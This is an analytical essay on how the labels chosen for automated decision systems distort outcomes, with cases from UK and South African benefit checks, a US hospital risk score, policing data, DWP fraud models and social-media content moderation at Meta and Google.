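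The travel data was least reliable in Northern Ireland, where people could fly out of a local airport, return through Dublin and drive home across an open border. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there and found that 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible. In the rest of the UK the figure was about 60%. Gaps in the Home Office's data on these routes were already documented.

### "As expected"

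In mid-November 2025, after the complaints had reached the press and Parliament, HMRC told the Cabinet Office in an internal report that the exchange of data "continues to work as expected and agreed". It still predicted that about 64% of cases would prove ineligible. The Detail obtained the report through a freedom of information request.

HMRC was right about the exchange in the narrow sense that the Home Office sent files complying with their agreement, although HMRC hadn't expected the files to cover five years. But a successful transfer doesn't show whether the people in them live abroad, and the 64% prediction turned out to be far too high.

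HMRC estimates that the first expansion saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had originally assumed for the year. It now expects to save less than the £366 million it had forecast over five years. It defended checking only people with suspicious travel records by pointing out that the alternative was to ask every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically.

That is a good argument for sending letters, but it doesn't justify stopping payments before anyone can reply. Child Benefit is about £27 a week for a first child and £18 for each further child. Paying the 9,300 ineligible families for one more month would have cost between £1 million and £2 million, assuming most had one or two children. Immediate suspension therefore accounted for only a small part of the £60 million. HMRC had argued internally that suspension prompts people to get in touch. That is probably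 true, but a warning that payments will stop in a month also gives them a reason to respond.

HMRC adopted roughly this approach when it restarted the scheme in March 2026. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. It also restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail journeys to the travel data, and excluded Northern Ireland residents who travel to Ireland. By late July it had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new cases, and almost half of the closed cases were ineligible.

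The improvement in precision is modest. If HMRC had checked payroll records first in 2025, about half of the remaining cases would have been ineligible too. More of the new cases may prove ineligible as HMRC closes them, since ineligible cases took longest to close last time. For eligible families, the larger benefit so far is that after a mistaken match they have to do some paperwork instead of losing a month's money.

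### Bank deposits as income in South Africa

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for working-age adults who had lost their livelihoods in the Covid-19 lockdown. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checked applicants against several government databases and rejected 2.1 million people because they appeared in Unemployment Insurance Fund records. SASSA later said that up to 85% of these rejections, or almost 1.8 million, may have been wrong, according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant is not keeping people out of work, evidence shows* (2026).

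In April 2022 the government added a monthly check of applicants' bank accounts. Anyone who received R350 or more in a month could lose the grant. The Department of Social Development said it had introduced the test to stay within a budget for 10.5 million people, but only 5.2 million qualified. The government raised the limit to R624 in August, and by October it was paying about 7.5 million people a month. Payments had begun only in June, so some of that increase may reflect a slow start.

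An out-of-date insurance record is a data fault that SASSA could fix by updating the database, but even an accurate bank statement can be misleading. Suppose an unemployed woman receives R400 from her sister for a child's school shoes and R300 from a neighbour towards a funeral. These deposits total R700 and put her over the limit, although she has earned nothing and may have spent all the money within a day.

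The state can fairly answer that some gifts are a form of income. If a brother sends R2,000 every month, his sister has more to live on than someone without that support, and a grant for people in distress might reasonably take that into account. But a test based only on the size of deposits can't distinguish regular support from money for a funeral.

Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules in court. On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour. EWN's *Court rules SASSA's 2023 regulations limiting access to SRD grant unconstitutional* (2025) reported that the court struck down the strict definitions of "income" and "financial support" and the requirement to apply online. Judge Leonard Twala held that one-off payments and gifts should not count as income, and ordered the government to raise the grant and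 the income limit over time.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, reports that the Treasury's lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, said the campaigners' demands would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion, depending on how far the grant and the limit rose. The department had earlier estimated that the ruling would cost R60 billion a year, according to Business Day's *Treasury's austerity resolve put to test after SRD court ruling* (2025).

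These estimates are relevant to whether South Africa can afford a more generous grant, but much less relevant to whether money for a funeral is income, because the R93–139 billion depends on increases in the grant and the income limit. A government that can't afford to pay everyone who is poor enough can openly set a lower limit. If it instead saves money by defining income loosely, people lose the grant because they happened to receive a deposit, and they aren't necessarily the least poor.

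Marcus argued that no system for millions of applicants could be perfectly accurate and that "some compromises have to be made". Herman van Eeden, for the department and SASSA, said that about 15 million people were on the system and that human checks would bring "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected.

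Appeals seem to have corrected few of these errors. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that campaigners told the court the databases wrongly excluded applicants 33% of the time and SASSA rejected 99% of appeals. Both figures come from one side of a lawsuit, but even if the second is accurate, it is poor evidence that SASSA's first decisions were correct. *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (Fasken, 2025) explains that the High Court had to order SASSA to let people submit new evidence on appeal. An official who reviews the same bank statement under the same definition will usually reach the same answer.

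The appeal judges reserved their decision and had still not given it when the department briefed Parliament, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The government has extended the grant to March 2028, and its plan for permanent income support is on hold until the court rules.

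## Choosing what a model is trained to predict

South Africa's income limit was a written rule, so campaigners could read it and challenge it in court. When software learns a category from past cases, there may be no written rule to read, because the category's meaning comes mostly from the label the developer picked.

### How a label becomes a category

Suppose a hospital can afford extra nursing for 300 of its 10,000 patients and wants to give it to those in greatest need. Its records have no column for need. The software developer could pay doctors to rate each patient's need, but it is cheaper to use a number already recorded, such as the cost of each patient's care. The developer then trains a model to predict patients' costs in one year from their records the year before, and the hospital gives the extra nursing to the 300 patients with the highest predictions. These predictions are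 forecasts of spending, though staff may call them need scores. Testing the model on patient records held back from training would not reveal the difference, because that test also compares predictions with costs.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, explain this by dividing such a system into two parts. A measurement model links the label to the construct it stands for, and a prediction model estimates the label from the records. Held-out data can test the prediction model but not the measurement model, because the data don't include the construct. Developers often leave the measurement model unstated. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine decisions, all of which assume that the label and the construct are the same.

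The choice often depends on what data the developers can get. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten recent papers on software that reads patients' notes to help doctors make decisions. Where the label did not match the clinical goal, the developers had chosen it because of the datasets available. They justified continuing by pointing to other goals, and vague descriptions of what a tool did could hide its limits. Ten papers are too few to show how common this is, but Passi and Barocas saw similar pressure inside a company.

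### Equal scores and unequal need

A label does the most harm when it understates the construct it is meant to measure by a larger amount for one group than for another. This is called label bias.

Let C be a patient's need, counted as the number of chronic illnesses, Y the label, which is the yearly cost of care, and S the model's score. The model is calibrated to the label if, in each group, patients with a score of s go on to cost s on average. Suppose that care costs k for each illness, but that patients in group B receive care worth d less than equally ill patients in group A. Then, among patients with a score of s,

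- in group A, s = k × (average C)
- in group B, s = k × (average C) − d

Solving for average need gives s/k in group A and (s + d)/k in group B. In symbols,

E[C | S = s, B] − E[C | S = s, A] = d/k.

If each illness costs $2,000 a year and the shortfall is also $2,000, patients with a score of $8,000 have four illnesses on average in group A and five in group B. A patient in group B has to be sicker to get the same score. If the shortfall differs between scores, the gap in illnesses does too.

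More data would not help, because it would only make the cost predictions more accurate. Checking the model separately for each group would not help either if the check compares predicted costs with actual costs, because the model would pass for both.

### The American care programmes

American hospitals used a commercial model with this fault to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines this model. By industry estimates, products of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

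The researchers worked with one large academic hospital and followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. They had the model's inputs, label and scores, together with the patients' medical records, which is access outsiders rarely get. The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict their total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

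At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, less well-controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These results matter because the count of conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits despite being sicker, so the count may understate the gap.

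The model's cost predictions showed little bias towards either Black or white patients, which is what its makers would normally check. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Comparing average spending would have hidden this gap, because Black patients had more illness to treat and so cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540).

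All of these patients had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the shortfall. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to a clinic or get time off work, and that some Black patients distrust doctors or receive worse treatment from them. In a trial they cite, Black patients were randomly assigned to doctors and took up more preventive care if the doctor was Black.

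The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation. The researchers compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The abstract presents 46.5% as what fixing the disparity would achieve, which is too strong. The swaps relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance. They also never replaced a healthier white patient above the line with a sicker white patient below it. The figure is better read as a measure of how large the disparity was. The researchers also directly tested what a hospital could achieve by changing the label.

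### Training on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They looked at the top 3% of scores in the remaining third of the data.

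| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others, so a developer who looked only at predictive performance could justify choosing any of them. But the Black share of the group nearly doubled between the first model and the third.

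The table does not prove that counting conditions is the correct choice. A count gives mild asthma the same weight as a failing kidney. The programmes exist partly to save money, so cost is a more reasonable label than it first appears. There is also a good case for avoidable cost, because these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies. All three labels rest on the assumption that the patients in greatest need will benefit most from extra care.

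After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data. Among 3,695,943 patients, the manufacturer found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer's replication is strong confirmation because it had little to gain from finding the fault. However, the 84% reduction comes from an experiment and does not show what happened to patients afterwards.

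Later work suggests that a developer who has to use cost as the label can still improve a model by giving it less information. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict future cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. One model used 150 facts about each patient, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients.

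Past spending helps a model identify people who receive less care for the same illness, which improves its forecasts of cost but worsens its ranking of people by need. Without data on past spending, the model has to rely on how ill people are.

### Arrest as a label for offending

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues developed the same argument for models that predict crime, which usually learn from arrests. Arrests depend on where the police are as well as on what people do. The researchers cite a study of Seattle in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another study measured speeding with movement data from mobile phones and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even where drivers sped equally. For violent crime, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite Fogliato and colleagues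 (2021) as evidence that the gap between offending and arrest is not random.

If a model is trained to predict arrests, giving it a person's neighbourhood can add to the distortion caused by uneven policing instead of correcting for it. Suppose the police make an arrest for one theft in two in a heavily policed district, and for one in five in a quieter district. Two men, one from each district, have three arrests each. The first has probably committed about six thefts and the second about 15. Suppose also that thieves in both districts average ten thefts over the same period, and that each man's future thefts will fall halfway between his own past and that average. The first man would then commit about eight thefts and be arrested for four, while the second would commit about 12.5 and be arrested for 2.5. A model that used only their arrest records would score the two men equally, but one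 that also used the neighbourhood would score the first man as the higher risk, although he would commit fewer thefts.

| | Past arrests | Likely past thefts | Future thefts | Future arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed district | 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Quieter district | 3 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

A model given only the men's past arrests gives them the same score. If the developer adds the district, the model correctly predicts more arrests for the first man and so ranks him as the greater risk, although he will commit fewer thefts.

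Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a model predicts the label as well as its inputs allow. Let M be the amount by which an extra input changes its prediction for a person, and C the true outcome. The extra input then changes the model's average squared error on the true outcome by

E[M²] − 2E[MC].

The first term is never negative, so the input reduces the error only if its adjustments follow the true outcome closely enough for the second term to outweigh the first. In the example, the adjustments move predictions in the wrong direction, and the average squared error on thefts rises from about 54 to 58. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise, more information generally helps.

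How often this happens with real crime is uncertain. The researchers had records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, including who was later rearrested, but nobody had a record of later offences, so they simulated those under different assumptions about location. When people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, the model without location was better. When they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, the model with location was better. Police departments would say that they send officers where there is more crime, which is often true. But a developer cannot tell from arrest data which assumption is right, so she has to decide what she believes about policing before she can choose the inputs.

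### Fraud, error and refusal in Universal Credit

Benefit fraud poses the same difficulty as crime, because an agency knows only about the cases its staff have examined. New claimants of Universal Credit in Britain can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possibly fraudulent requests, which an employee then approves or refuses. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the department began using the model in 2021–22 and trained it on historical claimant data and fraud referrals.

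DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025), describes the output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent. It describes the label only as "based on historic Advances outcome data", and DWP withholds details of the training data. The department often says that fraudsters could use such information to evade detection. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud software and found that the department had fully answered seven.

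How the department evaluates the model is a better clue to the definition. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if the employee then refuses the advance. Elsewhere it describes these cases as "confirmed to be fraudulent" by a human decision maker. But an employee could presumably refuse someone who made an honest mistake or could not produce a document in time. If the department also trains the model on refusals, the model learns to predict who will fail the check, and some of those people will be honest.

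The model flagged applicants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused flagged applicants in the older group only 0.58 times as often as those in the younger group. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and said it would retrain the model. The model also flagged foreign nationals at 2.27 times the rate of British nationals, and staff refused flagged applicants from both groups at about the same rate.

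Equal refusal rates show that the flags were equally justified only if a refusal means the same thing in both groups. If honest foreign nationals find it harder to satisfy staff, perhaps because their documents are unfamiliar, staff would refuse more of them, and the assessment would count each refusal as a correct flag. The assessment contains no evidence that this happens, but it could not have detected the problem because it treats every refusal as correct.

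DWP's defence is that a person makes every decision. Employees do not see a risk score or know that the model sent them the case, and the department mixes in some low-risk requests so that they don't assume the worst. Those are sensible precautions against staff deferring to a computer. The department adds that advances that staff approve after a flag typically arrive one day later than others, and that the alternatives are to check nobody or everybody. For an applicant whom staff clear, a day's delay is a small enough harm that even a fairly imprecise model could justify it. The harm is larger for an honest applicant who gets no advance, even though she can apply again or appeal.

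The department also reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection. The precision can't be calculated from that ratio alone, because the ratio would be the same if staff refused 6% of flagged requests and 2% of random ones, or 60% and 20%.

In 2026 the department was testing another model, which selects existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews. In these reviews, staff re-examine whether a claimant's payments are right. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports the department's argument that staff will still make every decision and that reviews have already saved £1.7 billion. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. But that figure is also a reason to use a model, since a good one could spare many people a pointless review.

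Past reviews would be an obvious source of labels for such a model, though the article does not say what DWP used. A label of "any payment error" would include much more than fraud. DWP overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024–25, and £1 billion of that came from mistakes by officials, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. Claimants also make honest mistakes. Any payment error is close to the right target if reviews are meant to correct payments, but it would be the wrong one for choosing whom to investigate for fraud, because a parent who misread a form would get the same label as someone who claimed for a child who doesn't exist.

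### Five sources of target variable bias

A label can mislead for reasons other than being a poor stand-in. Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of what they call "target variable bias", meaning systematic differences between the outcome that decision-makers care about and the recorded one. The table applies each source to a model used to advise judges on whether to release defendants before trial.

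| Source | How it could affect the bail model |
|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Court records show arrests, and the judge is worried about offences. |
| Intervention effects | Past defendants stayed out of trouble because a court supervised them, so similar people look safe to release without supervision. |
| Selective labels | Nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have offended if released. |
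| Selection bias | Judges released few people from one group, so the model has little evidence about that group and predicts worse for it. |
| Confounding | A judge released a man because his employer spoke up for him. The job also kept him out of trouble, but the file does not mention it. |

Measurement error can affect any label. The other four arise only when the decision can change the outcome or determine whether anyone observes it, which is true of most decisions an agency would want a model for. They can also combine. If the bail model learns mainly from defendants with supportive employers, it will underestimate the risk of releasing people with the same file but no job, even if every arrest in the data corresponds to a real offence.

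The effects of past interventions can also distort the hospital's predictions. A patient who received extra nursing last year may have stayed out of hospital because of it. A model trained on his later costs or illnesses would then give low scores to similar patients, even though they are the kind the programme helps.

### Is an imperfect model still better than a person?

Defenders of these models reply that the alternative, human judgement, is also flawed. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge a long line of research in which statistical predictions outperformed experts at many tasks. But studies usually score both the model and the expert on how well they predict the recorded label. If that label is the cost of care, a doctor who is trying to find the sickest patients will score worse than a model trained to predict cost, and her score is little evidence of whether she is good at her job.

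Obermeyer and colleagues compared the hospital's existing selection process with their own cost model on illness as well as cost. The patients who actually entered the programme, 1.3% of the sample, had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. Filling the same number of places with the patients ranked highest by the model would have covered 4.7%. Even with a questionable label, selecting patients with the model would have covered more illness than the existing process did.

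The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. The commercial score determined which patients they considered, and eligibility rules limited whom they could enrol. They may also have known which patients would make use of a nurse. Still, they did little to correct the score's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

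A model trained on chronic conditions would have done better than either the doctors or the cost model. With the same number of places, it would have covered 7.6% of active conditions, and 29.2% of the patients it chose would have been Black. The hospital's results are a good argument for using a model to choose patients but no reason to keep total cost as the label.

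## Labelling content as harmful

Social media posts come with no record of whether they are harmful, so companies that want software to find harmful posts have to create the labels themselves, usually by paying people to read and judge posts. A developer working with hospital records can at least use the recorded cost of each patient's care as a label.

### From the policy to the removed post

Suppose a platform wants to protect its users from abuse. Its policy team writes a public rule against attacking people for who they are, then longer private instructions for raters on handling jokes, quotations and song lyrics. Several raters judge each post in a sample. The platform combines their answers into one label per post and uses the labels to train a classifier, a model that scores new posts by how likely they are to break the rule. The platform removes posts with very high scores and sends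 those with middling scores to a human reviewer.

The reviewers' decisions then become new labels. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes this in its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), a response to its outside advisers. Reviewers mark which policy a post violates, and Meta uses their decisions to train its classifiers. It also sends reviewers the kinds of post that its classifiers handle badly. A mistake in the reviewers' instructions can therefore affect posts that no reviewer ever sees.

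The instructions moderators follow may not match a platform's public rules. In 2026, the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, ruled that Meta had wrongly removed two videos of harassment on buses. In one, from India, a woman confronts a man who had allegedly tried to grope her. Both captions made clear that the person posting was concerned about women's safety. NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta* reports that the Board found gaps between Meta's public policies and its internal guidance, which appeared to require moderators to remove some sexual footage even when the person posting it meant to condemn harassment. Moderators could therefore remove such posts wrongly even when they followed the guidance exactly.

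### Three votes out of five

The simplest way to combine ratings is a majority vote. A post that three of five raters call harmful then gets the same "harmful" label as a post that all five call harmful, and a classifier trained on these labels treats both as equally clear examples. The first post's label doesn't record that two raters disagreed, who they were or what they saw in the post.

A post's label may also depend on which raters happened to be working. Suppose 60% of the company's raters would call a certain post harmful. A majority vote of five raters picked at random would label it harmless 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for 101 raters. A larger panel therefore gives a more consistent label, but the 40% who disagree then almost never affect it.

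Adding raters to a panel makes its labels more consistent, but also more often wrong when most raters misunderstand the post. Suppose a post is friendly teasing in regional slang that only one rater in five knows, and everyone else takes it for an insult. A panel of five that decides by majority vote will label it harmful 94% of the time, and a panel of nine will do so 98% of the time.

A company can keep some of this information by training the classifier to predict the share of raters who object, so that the first post gets 0.6 instead of "harmful". But the company still can't tell from that score why the raters disagreed.

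### What a disagreement rate leaves out

Raters may split three to two because the post is ambiguous, because some of them are careless, or because they have different ideas of what is offensive. The disagreement rate is the same in each case. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a kind of measurement, and adapt methods from psychology and survey research to separate the causes. In their model, the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t depends on

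f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ),

where μⱼ is the interpretation that raters share. The table explains the other terms, using examples of the kind the researchers give.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| βⱼ | Difficulty of the item | Nobody can tell whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is sarcastic | Show raters the whole conversation |
| ρᵢ | A rater's lasting tendency | One rater regularly misses sarcasm | Train the rater |
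| σᵢⱼₜ | Momentary noise | A tired rater makes a slip | Ask again another day |
| δᵢⱼ | A stable difference of interpretation | Two raters always disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive | Keep both answers |

If δᵢⱼ is zero for everyone, each item has one correct label and raters differ only in how reliably they find it. Otherwise, raters can disagree without anyone making a mistake, and a majority vote picks the most popular interpretation.

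Telling these causes apart takes more than one round of ratings, because a tired rater will probably give a different answer next week, while a rater with a different standard will give the same one again. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four people had judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each answer. Two months later, the same people judged all the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were.

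When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, items varied more than raters did, with standard deviations of 0.74 for items and 0.30 for raters on the model's scale. When they counted only answers that the rater later rejected, raters varied more, with standard deviations of 1.19 for raters and 0.05 for items. In a third analysis, some pairs of raters were consistently more or less likely to accept each other's answers. The researchers concluded that the disagreement came mainly from stable differences between people.

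That conclusion is tentative. Four people are too few to estimate well how much raters differ, and one person unusually willing to reject his own past answers could have produced much of the second result. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two raters may agree because they share a bad shortcut. The researchers have not yet applied the method to ratings of offensive language, where people's standards probably differ more than they do over the logic of two sentences.

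### Dialect and toxicity scores

The best-known case of raters misjudging a group's speech concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined datasets used to train toxicity classifiers, which score how offensive a text is. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American.

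Some of that gap could have reflected real differences between the tweets, so the researchers' experiment with raters is more informative. Raters who knew that a tweet was in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so the label depended on what they knew about the dialect as well as on the words. The lower ratings weren't necessarily right, because some raters may have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a 2022 survey of the field, warns of the opposite risk, that mentioning the dialect can strengthen a rater's biases.

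In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated posts in African American English as more toxic, while the raters' race made no difference to these ratings. Recruiting a racially mixed panel might therefore not be enough to fix the labels.

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to fix the model instead, by training a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from relying on signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false positives on text in that dialect and barely affected performance on hate speech. But testing that performance against the raters' labels still assumes the raters were right.

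More recent evidence suggests that classifiers still rely too much on which words a message contains. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five openly available systems, from a keyword list to two current "guard models" (language models built to detect harmful text), in eleven languages. The test sentences included the same word in both hateful and harmless messages, such as a slur used as an attack in one and as a term of solidarity in another. The researchers measured how reliably each system ranked the hateful messages above the harmless ones, and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers.

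The systems did worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Roman alphabet. The gap between the best-served and worst-served languages therefore grew as the systems improved.

Counting only false positives can hide how poorly a system handles a language. A keyword filter that contains no Swahili words will never flag a harmless Swahili message, so it appears to treat Swahili speakers fairly, but it will miss every threat made against them in Swahili. Sabadin and colleagues found that a system could appear fairest in the language it handled worst.

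Their tests compare languages, so they cannot show whether current classifiers still penalise African American English as heavily as those of 2019 did. The researchers tested no commercial services, and two of the three work for the company Tuteliq. They also argue that software should judge what a message does. An unknown adult who writes "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a 13-year-old is isolating a child, while an older brother who writes the same words may be planning a birthday present. Their description of the problem is persuasive, but they did not test whether a system designed this way would work better, because no suitable test sets exist for such messages.

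### Meta's rule on "shaheed"

Raters can mislabel a post because they misunderstand it, even when the rule is good. Meta's moderators also removed legitimate posts by correctly following a flawed rule. The company keeps a private list of dangerous people and organisations, which includes everyone on several American government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. Meta used to remove any post that called a person on the list "shaheed", an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr".

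Meta presumed the word was praise, so it denied these posts the exceptions it normally makes for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. It also gave their authors severe "strikes", which could lead to the loss of an account.

But people also use "shaheed" for someone who dies in an accident, a natural disaster or a war, and for victims of terrorism. It is also a first name. *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, the Oversight Board's March 2024 opinion, gives examples of posts that the rule would remove. One is a complaint about the state of a local road named after a man on the list. Another is a human rights campaigner's post condemning a government for executing a listed man without trial.

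Removing these posts was correct under the rule, so an auditor checking moderators' decisions against it would have found no errors. The operational definition was "calls a listed person shaheed", while the construct that justified removal was praise that could contribute to violence. The Board distinguished these removals from mistakes that the rule encouraged, such as removing a post that uses the word for someone not on the list. Better training for moderators could reduce those mistakes, but the resident's complaint about the road would still be removed because it breaks the rule as written.

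Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The company had known for years that the rule was a problem. It began a review in 2020 but failed to reach agreement, and asked the Board for advice in February 2023.

The Board recommended that Meta stop treating the word as a violation in itself. Meta should remove a post using the word only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one (or advocacy of doing so), or a reference to an event Meta had designated as violent. Even then, the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation should apply.

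The Board had also commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties in Gaza. This is good evidence that the word is usually used innocently. It is weaker evidence about the rule, which did not apply to most of the posts because they mentioned nobody on the list. The researchers also could not see posts that Meta had already removed.

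The case for keeping the ban was serious. Some people the Board consulted feared that tolerating the word would gradually make terrorism seem normal. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024), a campaign group's response to the opinion, warned that looser rules could cause real-world harm. A ban on a word is also easier to apply consistently to billions of posts than a judgement about what each writer meant. The Board accepted that some extremists use the word to glorify killers, but found no research showing that its use caused violence. It thought the ban's damage to ordinary speech outweighed the risk of allowing the word.

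Meta had proposed six signals of violence and worried that using only three would let dangerous posts through. Before deciding, it had staff label real posts under the proposed guidance to see what the change would allow. In July 2024 it accepted the Board's version, saying the three signals captured the most potentially harmful content, but it gave no figures in its announcement. It also refused to publish the accuracy of its classifiers by language, so outsiders still can't check whether Arabic speakers face more mistakes than English speakers.

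The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* states that the number of posts per day that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views was 19.5% higher between October 2024 and April 2025 than between March and August 2024. The rule change probably contributed to this increase, but the Board had no comparison group, and events in the news also affect how often people write about the dead. The figure doesn't show how many of the extra posts glorified violence.

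### A photograph for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the problem. A nurse then asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment. The father's phone automatically copied his photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them as child abuse. Google closed his account and reported him to the American clearinghouse for abuse images, according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). He lost his phone number and over ten years of emails and photographs.

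The police searched Mark's Google data and concluded that "no crime occurred". He sent their report to Google, which still refused to restore his account. The same thing happened to a father in Houston, one day after Mark's troubles began.

This differs from the "shaheed" case because Google's written category was close to the right one. Its reviewers are supposed to confirm that an image meets the federal definition of child sexual abuse material. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who studies these crimes, told the newspaper that medical photographs do not meet it because "there's no abuse of the child". If she is right, Google made a classification error, and rewriting the definition would not have helped Mark.

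The reviewers needed information that the photographs didn't contain. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers could recognise medical conditions, but said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's pictures. It had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer watch it, but thought it probably showed a family morning with his wife and son. If reviewers in practice treat any explicit picture without visible illness as abuse, the definition they use no longer matches the legal one, and the category is also wrongly defined.

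The fathers' photographs were new, and Google found them with a classifier introduced in 2018 to recognise abuse images that nobody had reported before. Google has claimed "an incredibly low false positive rate" for an older method, which compares uploads with confirmed abuse images to find copies and close variants. That method's accuracy is not evidence of the classifier's accuracy.

Google disabled 270,487 accounts between January 2020 and June 2022. If only one in a thousand belonged to someone like Mark, that would be about 270 people, but nobody outside Google can work out the true number. The clearinghouse said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021, a count that included both fathers' sons.

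### How broad should the definition be?

Despite Mark's experience, there is good reason to look for new abuse images, because a previously unseen picture may show a child whom police can still rescue. A classifier that flagged only unmistakable cases would miss some of these children. Suzanne Haney, who chaired an American paediatricians' council on child abuse, told The New York Times that she applauded Google's efforts even though they had caught parents trying to do right by their children.

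A narrow definition can miss harmful speech, which can also have grave consequences. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment, commissioned by Facebook, which found that the company had done too little before 2018 to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar.

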